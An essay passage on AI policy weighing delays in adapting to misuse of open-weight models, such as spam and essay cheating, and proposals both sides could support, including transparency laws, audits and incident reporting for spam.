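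The objection is very weak for spam. Filters can adapt within days, and a delay adds only the harm done in the meantime. On the old estimate of $20 billion a year, spam costs Americans about $55 million a day. If a new trick doubled that cost and went unanswered for fifty days, it would add $2.7 billion. That is a lot of money, but the harm doesn't compound the way an epidemic does. The science-fiction magazine overwhelmed by chatbot-written stories in 2023 closed to submissions and reopened within weeks.

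Universities have been slow to adapt to cheating with AI. Students were using ChatGPT within weeks of its release, yet many universities still set unsupervised essays four years later. This delay is not a reason to withhold model weights, because students used closed chatbots to write essays from the start. Giving teachers more time to adapt would have required restricting ChatGPT.

### Proposals both sides could support

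The two camps agree on more than their arguments suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both sides support but the federal government has not enacted. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), co-written with AI 2027 authors, also backs developer transparency and independent audits. Amodei would start with transparency laws too, citing California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Transformer calls this step-by-step approach dangerously naive if, as Amodei predicts, very powerful AI is only a year or two away.

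Kapoor and Narayanan also partly agree with Amodei about testing models before release. They think voluntary tests, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But they object to licensing, under which a government decides which models anyone may publish, and Amodei's mandatory tests could come close to licensing for the best open models.

Existing transparency laws would need to cover more to help with spam. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, but those incidents involve dangers such as deaths or loss of control, so a company that closed 50,000 accounts for spamming would not have to report it. Legislators could require companies to regularly report how many accounts they closed for spam and what methods the spammers used, much as Narayanan and Kapoor asked in 2023. Email companies could use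 the information about methods immediately.

Audits could cover everyday harms at little extra cost. An auditor already testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks could also test how often it fabricates a scientific paper when asked, and how often a watermark detector wrongly flags honest writers' work. Both tests would be useful to universities without restricting open models.

Incident reporting is harder to apply to open models, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model cannot count incidents. Companies that run open models for paying customers could report instead, as could the email services and shops that receive the text. Figures from those services and shops would cover all the text they receive, including text from models running on private laptops, but would seldom show which model wrote it.
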